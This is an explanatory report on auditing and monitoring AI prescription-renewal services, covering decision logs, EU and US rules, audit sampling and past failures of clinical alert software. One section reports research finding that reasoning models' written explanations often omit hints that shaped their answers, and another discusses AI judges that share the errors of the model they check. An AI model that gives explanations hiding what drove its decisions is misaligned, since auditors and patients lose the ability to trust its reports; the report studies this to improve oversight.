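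The standard also needs to be specific enough that two auditors would apply it in the same way, such as "no anticoagulant renewal without a kidney result from the past 12 months". The proposal in Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses a looser benchmark, "established clinical standards and physician decision-making patterns". The second part allows auditors to use the decisions of the company's own physicians as the standard, and an audit done that way would largely repeat the concordance figures.

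### What a log must hold

An outsider who wants to reconstruct one renewal needs more than the AI's decision.

| What to record | What it would settle for the woman on apixaban |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the label photograph, the dispensing history, every question and answer word for word | Whether the AI asked about painkillers by name, and what she replied |
| Versions of the model, its instructions, the formulary and the interaction database | Whether an update had changed how the system handles cases like hers |
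| Output: the decision, the draft, and which fixed rules ran | Whether a hard stop failed or never ran |
| What the reviewer saw on screen | Whether the physician could see that her kidney test was a year old |
| How long the reviewer had the case open | Whether the physician could have read it |
| What the reviewer changed, and why | Whether anyone noticed a problem |
| The outcome: dispensing, complaints, hospital visits | Whether she got her tablets, and whether she bled |

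Review times can show that a physician did not review a case, such as when it was open for only two seconds, but they can't prove that a review was careful. A physician who had a case open for four minutes may have been reading it or may have been on the phone.

Model versions are easy to overlook. If a service runs on another firm's model, that firm may withdraw the old version within a year or two. An auditor can then still read what the system did but can't rerun it. An institution that hosts its own model, as the Shanghai hospital did for its pharmacists, can keep a copy of the old version.

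The outcome is the hardest item to capture, because a patient who bleeds will probably go to a hospital that has no link to Doctronic.

Doctronic's proposal commits the company to logging "every decision point" and keeping the log available for review. It does not specify what an entry must contain or how long the company must keep it. It also limits storage of patient data to what is clinically necessary for continuity of care and quality assurance, which protects privacy but lets the company decide when that need has ended. The agreement requires integrity checks on information, which matter because the company holds the record of its own mistakes. If the company sent the state a digital fingerprint of each day's log, an auditor could detect later changes without officials receiving any patient data.

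Patients have a weaker claim to the record than they would with an ordinary telehealth provider. Utah requires such providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts the AI. It leaves privacy law in force, so the woman may still have a federal right to see her health information. Public Citizen argues that disciplinary review and patient protection do not work properly without audit trails and preserved decision logs. A medical board investigating her renewal would have little evidence besides the company's account.

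### The model's own explanation

The proposal describes the log as "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". That is achievable when a decision follows a fixed rule. If ordinary code stops a renewal because the medicine is off the formulary, the log can record that rule as the complete reason.

A language model computes each word from billions of numerical weights, whether it is writing "approved: condition stable, no interactions reported" or any other text. Training favours explanations that people find sensible, but nothing in the process forces an explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

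In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what influenced the answer. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may disclose more, but someone would have to measure that for each model in use.

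A renewal request can contain hints too. The woman might type "my doctor always renews this, no fuss". If the AI approves the request and logs "stable condition" as the reason, an auditor can't tell from the log whether her remark affected the decision.

A better way to test whether the remark influenced the model is to rerun the case without it, keeping everything else the same. The auditor runs both versions perhaps 100 times each, since the same model can answer differently on different runs. If the approval rate drops from 95% to 60% without the remark, the remark influenced the model's answers. This test only works if the log holds the full inputs and the model version still exists.

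The written reasons still belong in the log as claims that an auditor can check. For example, an auditor can check "Patient denies taking NSAIDs" against the transcript.

### European duties to keep records

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let the deploying institution monitor how the system operates.

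EU law sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The law sets no such minimum for prescribing systems, but the requirement to record who verified the result would transfer easily to them.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, such as hospitals. Six months covers two 90-day renewals, while Utah gives patients up to four years to bring most malpractice claims. A sensible retention period for prescribing under this wording would be years, but data protection law favors shorter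 retention, and a company that prefers to delete logs early can cite the six-month minimum.

Both duties apply only to logs under the party's own control. A clinic might rent a renewal service that runs on another company's model, and each party would hold part of the record, so contracts need to settle in advance who keeps which part. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

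These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical technologies from August 2026 to August 2, 2028. The duties could change before then, because the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

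### American vendor disclosure, introduced and withdrawn

The United States addressed the problem through vendors. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and clinicians need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so most large vendors seek it.

In January 2024, ONC (2024) revised its certification criteria to cover "decision support interventions". Vendors that supplied predictive tools, including AI, as part of a certified system had to provide detailed "source attributes" for each tool, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). These attributes, often called a model card, include the tool's intended use, training data and test performance. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks and review their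 documentation every year.

ONC's final rule, released on October 28, 2026, removes the source-attribute and risk-management requirements from December 28, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Vendors will no longer submit plans for testing their systems in real use. They may also attest to their usability process for safety-critical functions instead of reporting test results, as was previously required.

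The rest of the rule is milder than the proposal. ONC proposed removing 34 of 60 criteria but removed 14. It kept the privacy and security criteria, which include records of who opened or changed a patient's chart. Those records could show whether a reviewing physician opened the woman's file, but not what an AI had told the physician.

ONC made the change because, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that at the proposal stage the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The developers are probably right about clinical users, since a physician with 72 seconds for a renewal won't read about training data. But an auditor and the committee that decides whether to buy the tool have time to read it, so a disclosure can be useful even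 if only one person at each hospital reads it once.

The rule also had limits from the start. A model card describes a tool in general and doesn't record individual decisions. The rule applied only to tools that came with a certified record system, so it probably never covered Doctronic, whose patients use the company's own web application. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Large health systems have the bargaining power to get it, but a rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

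### Who does the checking

Internal case review is the most common kind of audit and the easiest to arrange. Doctronic's reviewing physicians have complete access to the cases, but they work for the company whose product they review.

A hospital evaluation tests a tool on the hospital's own patients, before and after it comes into use. This is needed because a tool can perform much worse than its vendor reported, as happened with a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital can also link a tool's advice to what later happened to the patient, which an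 app company usually can't. However, the staff who evaluate a tool may be the ones who recommended buying it.

A third-party auditor works outside both the company and the institution, and usually has difficulty getting access. An auditor who can only send requests to the system can still learn a lot by submitting several hundred invented patients on apixaban, half of them taking ibuprofen under various brand names, to see whether it catches the interaction. Invented patients raise no privacy problem, but they don't show how real patients phrase things, so the auditor also needs real transcripts. The auditor's independence depends on who pays, who picks the cases and who may publish the results, and an auditor is closer to a consultant if the contract lets the company veto publication.

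Regulators can demand records that private auditors have to negotiate for. Utah's office must by law audit its participants, and EU deployers will have to cooperate with the authorities. But regulators tend to have few staff, and Utah has about 40 new proposals to assess.

These problems combine in the monthly reports under Doctronic's agreement. The company draws the random sample itself and sends the state only excerpts, without names, so officials can't phone the patients. The state could choose the case numbers itself and ask for the full log of each at almost no cost.

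### How many cases to read

Suppose that 0.5% of renewals are wrong and an auditor reads 100 out of 1,000, chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If a system makes five mistakes in every thousand renewals, an auditor who reads 50 cases has a chance of 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of finding at least one. The chances in the Utah example were slightly higher because it fixed the number of bad renewals at five. So an auditor who reads a tenth of the cases will find no mistakes more often than not.

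An auditor would need to review about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which takes six months at 100 cases a month. This assumes the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises 60% of them, like the reviewers in the earlier example, the chance of finding at least one among 100 cases falls from 39% to 26%.

Sampling by risk improves the odds without more reading. Say that 100 of the 1,000 renewals carry some warning sign, such as an anticoagulant, an old laboratory result or a patient over 75. The auditor reads 80 of these and 20 of the other 900. The average number of errors in the sample depends on where the five errors are:

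| Where the five errors are | Random 100 | 80 high-risk and 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the high-risk group, one elsewhere | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five outside the high-risk group | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the auditor has predicted the risks well, a sample weighted toward cases with warning signs contains six times as many errors as a random sample of the same size. If errors are unrelated to the warning signs, the two samples contain the same number on average. The weighted sample contains fewer only when errors cluster in cases without warning signs, so some of the sample should always come from those cases.

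An auditor who reads a risk-based sample has to weight the cases to estimate the overall error rate. If the auditor reads 80 of 100 high-risk renewals and 20 of 900 ordinary ones, each high-risk case read represents 1.25 renewals and each ordinary one represents 45. Three errors among the high-risk cases and none among the others would suggest about four errors in the 1,000 renewals, or 0.4%. A company that reported "three errors in 100" would make its system's error rate look eight times higher than that estimate, and a company that feared such headlines might go back to random sampling.

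Logs make better risk sampling possible. An auditor could pick cases in which the patient changed an answer midway, the reviewer approved within five seconds, or the system was in its first week on a new model. The woman's renewal would be picked under several such rules because of her drug and her old kidney test. But the log would not mention ibuprofen if nobody had asked her about it, so the auditor would have to phone her to find out.

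### Using one AI to check another

Software can read every case, which avoids the sampling problem. Doctronic's proposal includes an "LLM as a judge", a language model that checks Doctronic's conversations with patients, but does not specify which model it is or how often it is right.

The judge is most useful for choosing which cases people read. Suppose it flagged four of the five bad renewals and wrongly flagged 3% of the 995 sound ones. A physician would then read 34 cases and could find four errors, while a random sample of 100 would contain half an error on average. These numbers are invented, but a company could obtain real ones by planting known errors and counting how many the judge flags.

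The main weakness of using one AI model to judge another is that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the judge from another supplier may help less than it seems to. The judge also reads the same transcript as the AI it checks, so it can't supply a fact that the patient left out.

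Physicians should still read a random sample of the cases that the judge passed, because its mistakes in those cases would otherwise go unnoticed. The Shanghai pharmacists' study similarly recommended auditing the prescriptions that its model had not flagged.

### How often hospitals test their tools

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. It found that 81% used some form of AI, 54% used it for clinical decision support and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, so many depend on outside companies for information about how the tools work.

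Hospitals' testing of AI has lagged. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, collects several survey results. In one survey, 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias (worse performance for some groups of patients). In another, which counted only hospitals that had adopted AI, 70.7% had assessed accuracy and 56.9% had assessed bias. A third found that 44% had tested for bias on their own patients. The surveys counted different groups of hospitals, so the range matters more than any single figure. Between about 29% and 47% of hospitals had apparently not checked accuracy, and more had not checked for bias.

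Even these figures may overstate how much hospitals test their AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* used a survey in which hospitals reported what proportion of their own predictive AI had been tested locally for accuracy, for bias and after launch. A hospital counted as testing if it tested "most or all" of its tools, so it could still have several that nobody had checked. A single test years ago also counted the same as monthly tests. The question was about predictive models, which give a score that staff can compare with what happened, and a chatbot's free-text advice is harder to test.

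The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI on September 17, 2025. It recommends local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, also lists safety event reporting and assessment of risk and bias, and stresses that the guidance is not binding.

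In 2026 CHAI followed with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The certification covers an organisation's governance and safeguards, but it does not evaluate individual AI products or assess whether a use is appropriate, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out. A certified hospital should have a committee that checks whether a prescribing tool works, but certification is not evidence that it does. A company that renews prescriptions directly for patients falls outside the programme because it isn't a hospital.

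### Whether audits change practice

Most of the evidence comes from audits of clinicians. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012), a Cochrane review of 140 randomised trials, found that measuring clinicians' work and telling them the results typically raised the share of care that met the standard by 4.3 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points. Feedback worked better when initial performance was poor, when it came from a supervisor or colleague, when it was given more than once, and when it included a target and a plan.

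*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 47 primary care practices in which some clinicians received regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing with that of the best performers. Their rate fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, while the comparison group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the emails account for about five percentage points of the drop. Similar emails could tell physicians who review AI drafts how many planted errors they had missed.

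An audit of software can have a larger effect, because one correction reaches every later case. In an example from outside medicine, researchers reported in 2018 that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and they named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' updated products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies the original audit had not covered had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

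The comparison suggests that publication caused much of the improvement, though the companies were not randomly assigned to be audited and may have had other reasons to improve. Doctronic sends monthly reports to the state. The agreement does not require anyone to publish them, but Utah's public-records law may give outsiders access to some.

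## Monitoring after release

Audits examine past decisions at intervals, while post-market monitoring continues for as long as a product is in use. Prescribing software needs this monitoring because a test before release covers one version of the software, with the patients, drug codes and guidelines of that time, all of which change.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for effects on patients, such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all the others, the first evidence about patients' health will come from ordinary use, and only if someone collects it.

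### What changes after the test

Drift is a change in a system's performance that occurs because its working conditions no longer match those its developers built or tested it for. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the right answer.

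Covariate shift can worsen results without any change to the software. Suppose that a renewal AI wrongly approves 2% of the dangerous requests from patients under 75 and 10% of those from older patients. If older patients make a tenth of the dangerous requests, the AI wrongly approves 2.8% of them overall. The company then signs a contract with an insurer for retired people, older patients' share of the dangerous requests rises to 40%, and the overall rate rises to 5.2%. Splitting the rate by age shows that the AI was always weak with older patients, whereas someone who tracks only the overall rate will think that the AI has deteriorated.

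New guidelines cause concept drift. If cardiologists decided that everyone on apixaban needed a kidney test every six months instead of every year, a renewal that was correct in March could be wrong in April, even if the patient's health had not changed.

Other changes happen inside the software. Prescribing systems identify medicines by code numbers, and a rule that relies on an old code may stop working when a new one replaces it. A supplier's update to the underlying model can also alter results. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline in a model's performance can go unnoticed for months.

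### Tracking performance and reporting harm

Performance monitoring tracks the system's behaviour across all its cases, such as the share of apixaban requests it escalates each week. Harm reporting collects individual events, such as a patient who bled. If an update stops the AI asking about painkillers, the performance figures could show the change within days, possibly before anyone bleeds. But if the AI has applied a wrong dosing rule since launch, those figures will look steady, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a patient falls ill.

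Regulators have relied heavily on reports of harm from medicines since the 1960s. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and analysts look for reactions that turn up more often with one drug than with others. This works well for rare and striking reactions but badly when a drug causes a common illness, because a doctor who treats a 70-year-old for a heart attack seldom suspects a drug. Most side effects also go unreported.

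Harm from prescribing software is even harder to recognise. A doctor who treats the 74-year-old woman for a stomach bleed will find that she takes apixaban and ibuprofen, which fully explains the bleed. If the doctor reports the bleed at all, the report will probably name the two drugs and go to the FDA's database for medicines. Nobody would have a reason to mention the software that renewed the prescription.

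A software company can record every decision its product makes, so it can notice unusual behaviour without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem. Drug manufacturers don't have this advantage because they can't observe patients taking their medicines.

### The thyroid reminder that stopped

The best-documented silent failure of a medication alert occurred at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between 2009 and 2013, in rule-based software without AI. Wright, Hickman and colleagues had access to the source code and could work out what went wrong (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016).

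Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland. The hospital's outpatient record system therefore reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder, so it kept looking for code 40.

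The effect was almost invisible at first because patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as some of the earlier patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.

In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the system for a comparison of products when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. The team used the numbers from before and after the fault to estimate that 33,293 reminders should have appeared, but only 23,519 did, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. Because one patient can trigger many reminders, far fewer than 9,774 patients missed one. The team did not try to count how many patients were harmed.

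The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 of the system's active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires, had not appeared for 850 days. Somebody had apparently edited the wrong rule and added conditions on sex and smoking status with no values filled in, so no child could meet them. The automatic log of rule changes was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find this out.

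Two other faults at the hospital produced too many alerts, and users complained almost immediately. During one, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. People rarely notice when an alert is missing, however. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that many hospitals relied on user reports, the method least likely to reveal a missing alert.

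The hospital has since replaced that record system, but the underlying problem remains. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns in other organisations and record systems, including malfunctions after software upgrades and changes to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases involving codes for how a drug enters the body. Some produced false warnings, and others failed to produce warnings that were needed.

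An AI renewal service also depends on drug codes. A fixed rule that stops apixaban renewals for patients who take an NSAID has to recognise every product that contains ibuprofen, including cold remedies. If the drug database gives one of these products a new code and nobody updates the rule, the AI might approve the renewal even though it asked the right question and the patient answered honestly.

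### The risk calculator in English general practice

A second failure affected decisions about starting a medicine. QRISK2 estimated a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and English GPs used it to decide whom to offer a statin. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, the record system used by about 2,600 practices. By 2016 national guidance recommended statins for people whose risk exceeded 10%, if lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. The threshold had been 20% until 2014.

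The errors arose when the calculator filled in its form automatically from the patient's record. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some clinical codes were missing from the tool and that there were mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes into SystmOne's. A diagnosis could therefore be in a patient's record but not count towards the score. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got correct results.

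TPP identified the errors in April 2016. NHS England warned in a letter, reprinted in Pulse's *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error* (2016), that scores going back to 2009 might be wrong. The MHRA had the tool disabled, and Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the agency would also investigate whether the tool had stayed active for too long. The corrected version was in use by June. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice.

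Correcting past treatment was harder than correcting the software. The letter ranked four groups for review:

1. People not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more, and those with a condition that called for statins whatever the score.
2. People not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. People on statins whose score had been 10% or more and was now below 10%.
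4. People with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

TPP calculated the new scores from current records, so they could not show what the old scores should have been. Patients had grown older, and statins had lowered the cholesterol of those who took them. A patient on a statin with a new score of 8% might never have needed the drug, or might have a low score only because the drug was working. NHS England suggested explaining this to such patients and letting them choose whether to stay on the statin or try going without it, with a new score every year.

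The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to be low, and TPP said most errors were too small to change treatment. Neither estimated how many people had a heart attack or stroke after a wrongly low score.

English practices have since moved to a single coding system, SNOMED CT, and national guidance now recommends a newer calculator, QRISK3. These changes remove the translation that failed in 2016, but any calculator that reads records still needs a correct list of codes.

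As of early December 2026, no public account of an AI prescribing failure in 2025 or 2026 seems to be nearly as detailed as these two. The nearest equivalent is the outside security testing of Doctronic, which found weaknesses in the system rather than an injury to a patient. This may be because newer tools are safer, or because nobody has had the access that Wright's team had.

### What the law requires

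In the United States, a device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have reporting duties as well, but doctors' own practices do not. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

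A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission again before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Since late 2022, the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission if the device stays safe and effective. The plan also sets performance requirements for those changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For example, a plan for a renewal service might let the company add new brand names of ibuprofen to its interaction rule if the system still caught all 500 test cases. Letting the AI start new treatments would fall outside the plan and need a new review. These plans work less well when a supplier replaces the underlying model on its own schedule, because the manufacturer doesn't control that change.

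American law requires less monitoring of performance when no harm has occurred. In January 2025 the FDA recommended in non-binding draft guidance that manufacturers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. That September, in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), the agency asked how developers and hospitals detect drift in practice.

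Industry groups replied that manufacturers' existing quality systems, including complaint handling and feedback, are enough (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Their concern about duplication is reasonable, since a second system would cost money and might collect the same data. But complaint handling would have caught the mammogram for the baby boy and missed the thyroid reminder. Existing systems are enough only if manufacturers also use them to look for things that have stopped happening.

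The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). It also suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In November the head of ECRI, a non-profit that investigates the safety of medical products, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable and named no hospitals. Neither the paper nor the contract creates a duty for anyone yet.

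European device law already requires both kinds of monitoring. Under the Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer must run a surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk. Makers of class IIb and III devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk, which is closer to a duty to report drift than any American device rule.

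Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, even if nobody has been harmed. A device manufacturer may build this into its existing surveillance plan. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A manufacturer would therefore use device law to report that a patient bled after an AI wrongly renewed apixaban, and the AI Act to report that an AI unlawfully turned away disabled patients. Neither article will have practical effect for medical devices until the Act's high-risk rules apply to them in August 2028.

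Great Britain introduced its own surveillance rules on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan and actively look for problems, and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much closer to the EU's than before. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

| | Serious incident | Death or unexpected serious deterioration | Urgent threat to public health |
|---|---|---|---|
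| United States | 30 days | 30 days | 5 working days, if the company must take action |
| EU device law | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Great Britain, since June 2025 | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days |

These deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the event, so they never start if a hospital doesn't connect the woman's bleed with the company that renewed her apixaban.

### What adverse-event reports and recalls reveal

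Babic and colleagues collected the MAUDE reports for AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. These counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous, because their makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate a rate.

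The reports also left out basic facts. None included the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on other devices, 22% had no date and 13% omitted the occupation. Location is important because an AI tool may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

The labels on the reports were unreliable as well. Reporters classed 857 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, a relative had called the company about the glucose monitor, and nothing suggested that the device was involved. One injury followed a heart scan that wrongly found no problem because of an analyst's mistake, not a software error. In contrast, a system that sends heart alarms to staff had only two reports, but each described an emergency alert that had not reached the right person, a failure that could kill a patient if it happened again.

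The forms have a more basic problem, which better data entry can't solve. Each describes one event in one patient, but many AI errors are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy, but the device is badly wrong about the group. Similarly, a reviewer could defend renewing apixaban for one patient whose last kidney test was a year old, but an AI that did so for every such patient would be faulty.

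Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports from manufacturers on significant changes to training data and conditions of use, along with checks that similar patients get similar answers. These measures would fill much of the gap. But manufacturers would be reporting on themselves, and they may not know that the patients their tools are used on have changed.

Recalls also show what goes wrong after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events for 60 of 950 AI devices. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same regulatory route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109. After adjustment for other factors, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which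 suggests that better testing would have caught some of the faults.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the devices (12 devices), ahead of software faults (11). In their data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either MAUDE or the safety notices from 18 European countries. Some reports may have used a different product name, but outsiders apparently could not have foreseen the problems behind around half of the recalls from these sources.

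Low recall rates are hard to interpret. Manufacturers recalled 2% of the standalone software products in Ren's data and 12% of products that combined software with hardware. Software may be safer because it has no parts to overheat or break. But companies can fix software quickly with an update, and Lee and colleagues did not count updates that nobody had labelled as recalls. Most of the devices in these studies read medical images, and none used generative AI, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an AI that renews prescriptions would fail.

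### Tools outside device law

Makers of software that meets the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support have no duty to report through MAUDE, no matter how many doctors use it. Utah's renewal services are also outside the system, because the FDA has not applied its device rules to them. Several weaker arrangements partly fill the gap.

- Vendors of certified health records must still supply model cards for their predictive tools, but only until December 28, 2026. Babic and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the FDA might copy this idea.
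- Hospitals can send incident reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law protects from most use in lawsuits. Participation is voluntary. ECRI has extended its own network for reporting device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports.
- Contracts can require reports of harm, as Utah's agreements do, with a 24-hour limit in the stricter pilots.

Utah's contracts are the strongest of the three because the state can end them, but they cover only a few companies. A doctor who asks a general chatbot for a dose and gets a wrong answer has no obvious place to report it, and often has no reason to think anyone would act on a report. This gap is smaller in the EU, where software that checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions counts as a medical device.

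### A monitoring plan for AI renewals

The plan below uses invented numbers for a service that handles 400 apixaban requests a week.

Test patients are the quickest safeguard. Every night, and before any update goes live, the company runs invented cases like those an outside auditor would use. If the system misses a single hard stop for a drug, the company should stop renewals of that drug. It also needs to rebuild the test patients regularly from the current drug database, because outdated ones can miss a fault. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, a test patient from 2008 would have carried the old amiodarone code, so the reminder would have appeared as if nothing were wrong.

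Counts of real cases can catch faults that the test patients don't cover. Suppose a service handles 400 apixaban renewals a week and 2% of the patients say they take an NSAID. The rule should then stop about eight a week. If the rule works, the chance that it stops none in a week is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, so a single week without a stop justifies action. With only 40 requests a week, it would take about six weeks without a stop for that chance to fall to 1%, which is one reason small services should rely more on test patients.

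The escalation rate needs a different threshold, because it varies from week to week. If the AI normally escalates 28% of requests, it should escalate about 112 of 400, with a standard deviation of:

√(400 × 0.28 × 0.72) ≈ 9

A common rule is to investigate results more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means fewer than 85 or more than 139 escalations. Chance alone produces such a result about once in 370 weeks. But a company that checked 190 medicines separately every week would get about 27 false alarms a year, and its staff might start to ignore them, as doctors ignore drug alerts. It could check rarely requested medicines in groups and still check anticoagulants separately.

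The average should come from a fixed period after launch. If the company compared each week only with the week before, a slow decline like the thyroid reminder's would never cross the threshold.

| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | One missed hard stop | The software stops renewing that drug automatically |
| NSAID stops for apixaban | None in a week | The on-call physician puts anticoagulants back under prior review |
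| Escalation rate | Fewer than 85 or more than 139 in a week | The safety team investigates within two days |
| Patients' ages, medicines and missing data | A clear change from the launch period | The team recalculates results for each group |
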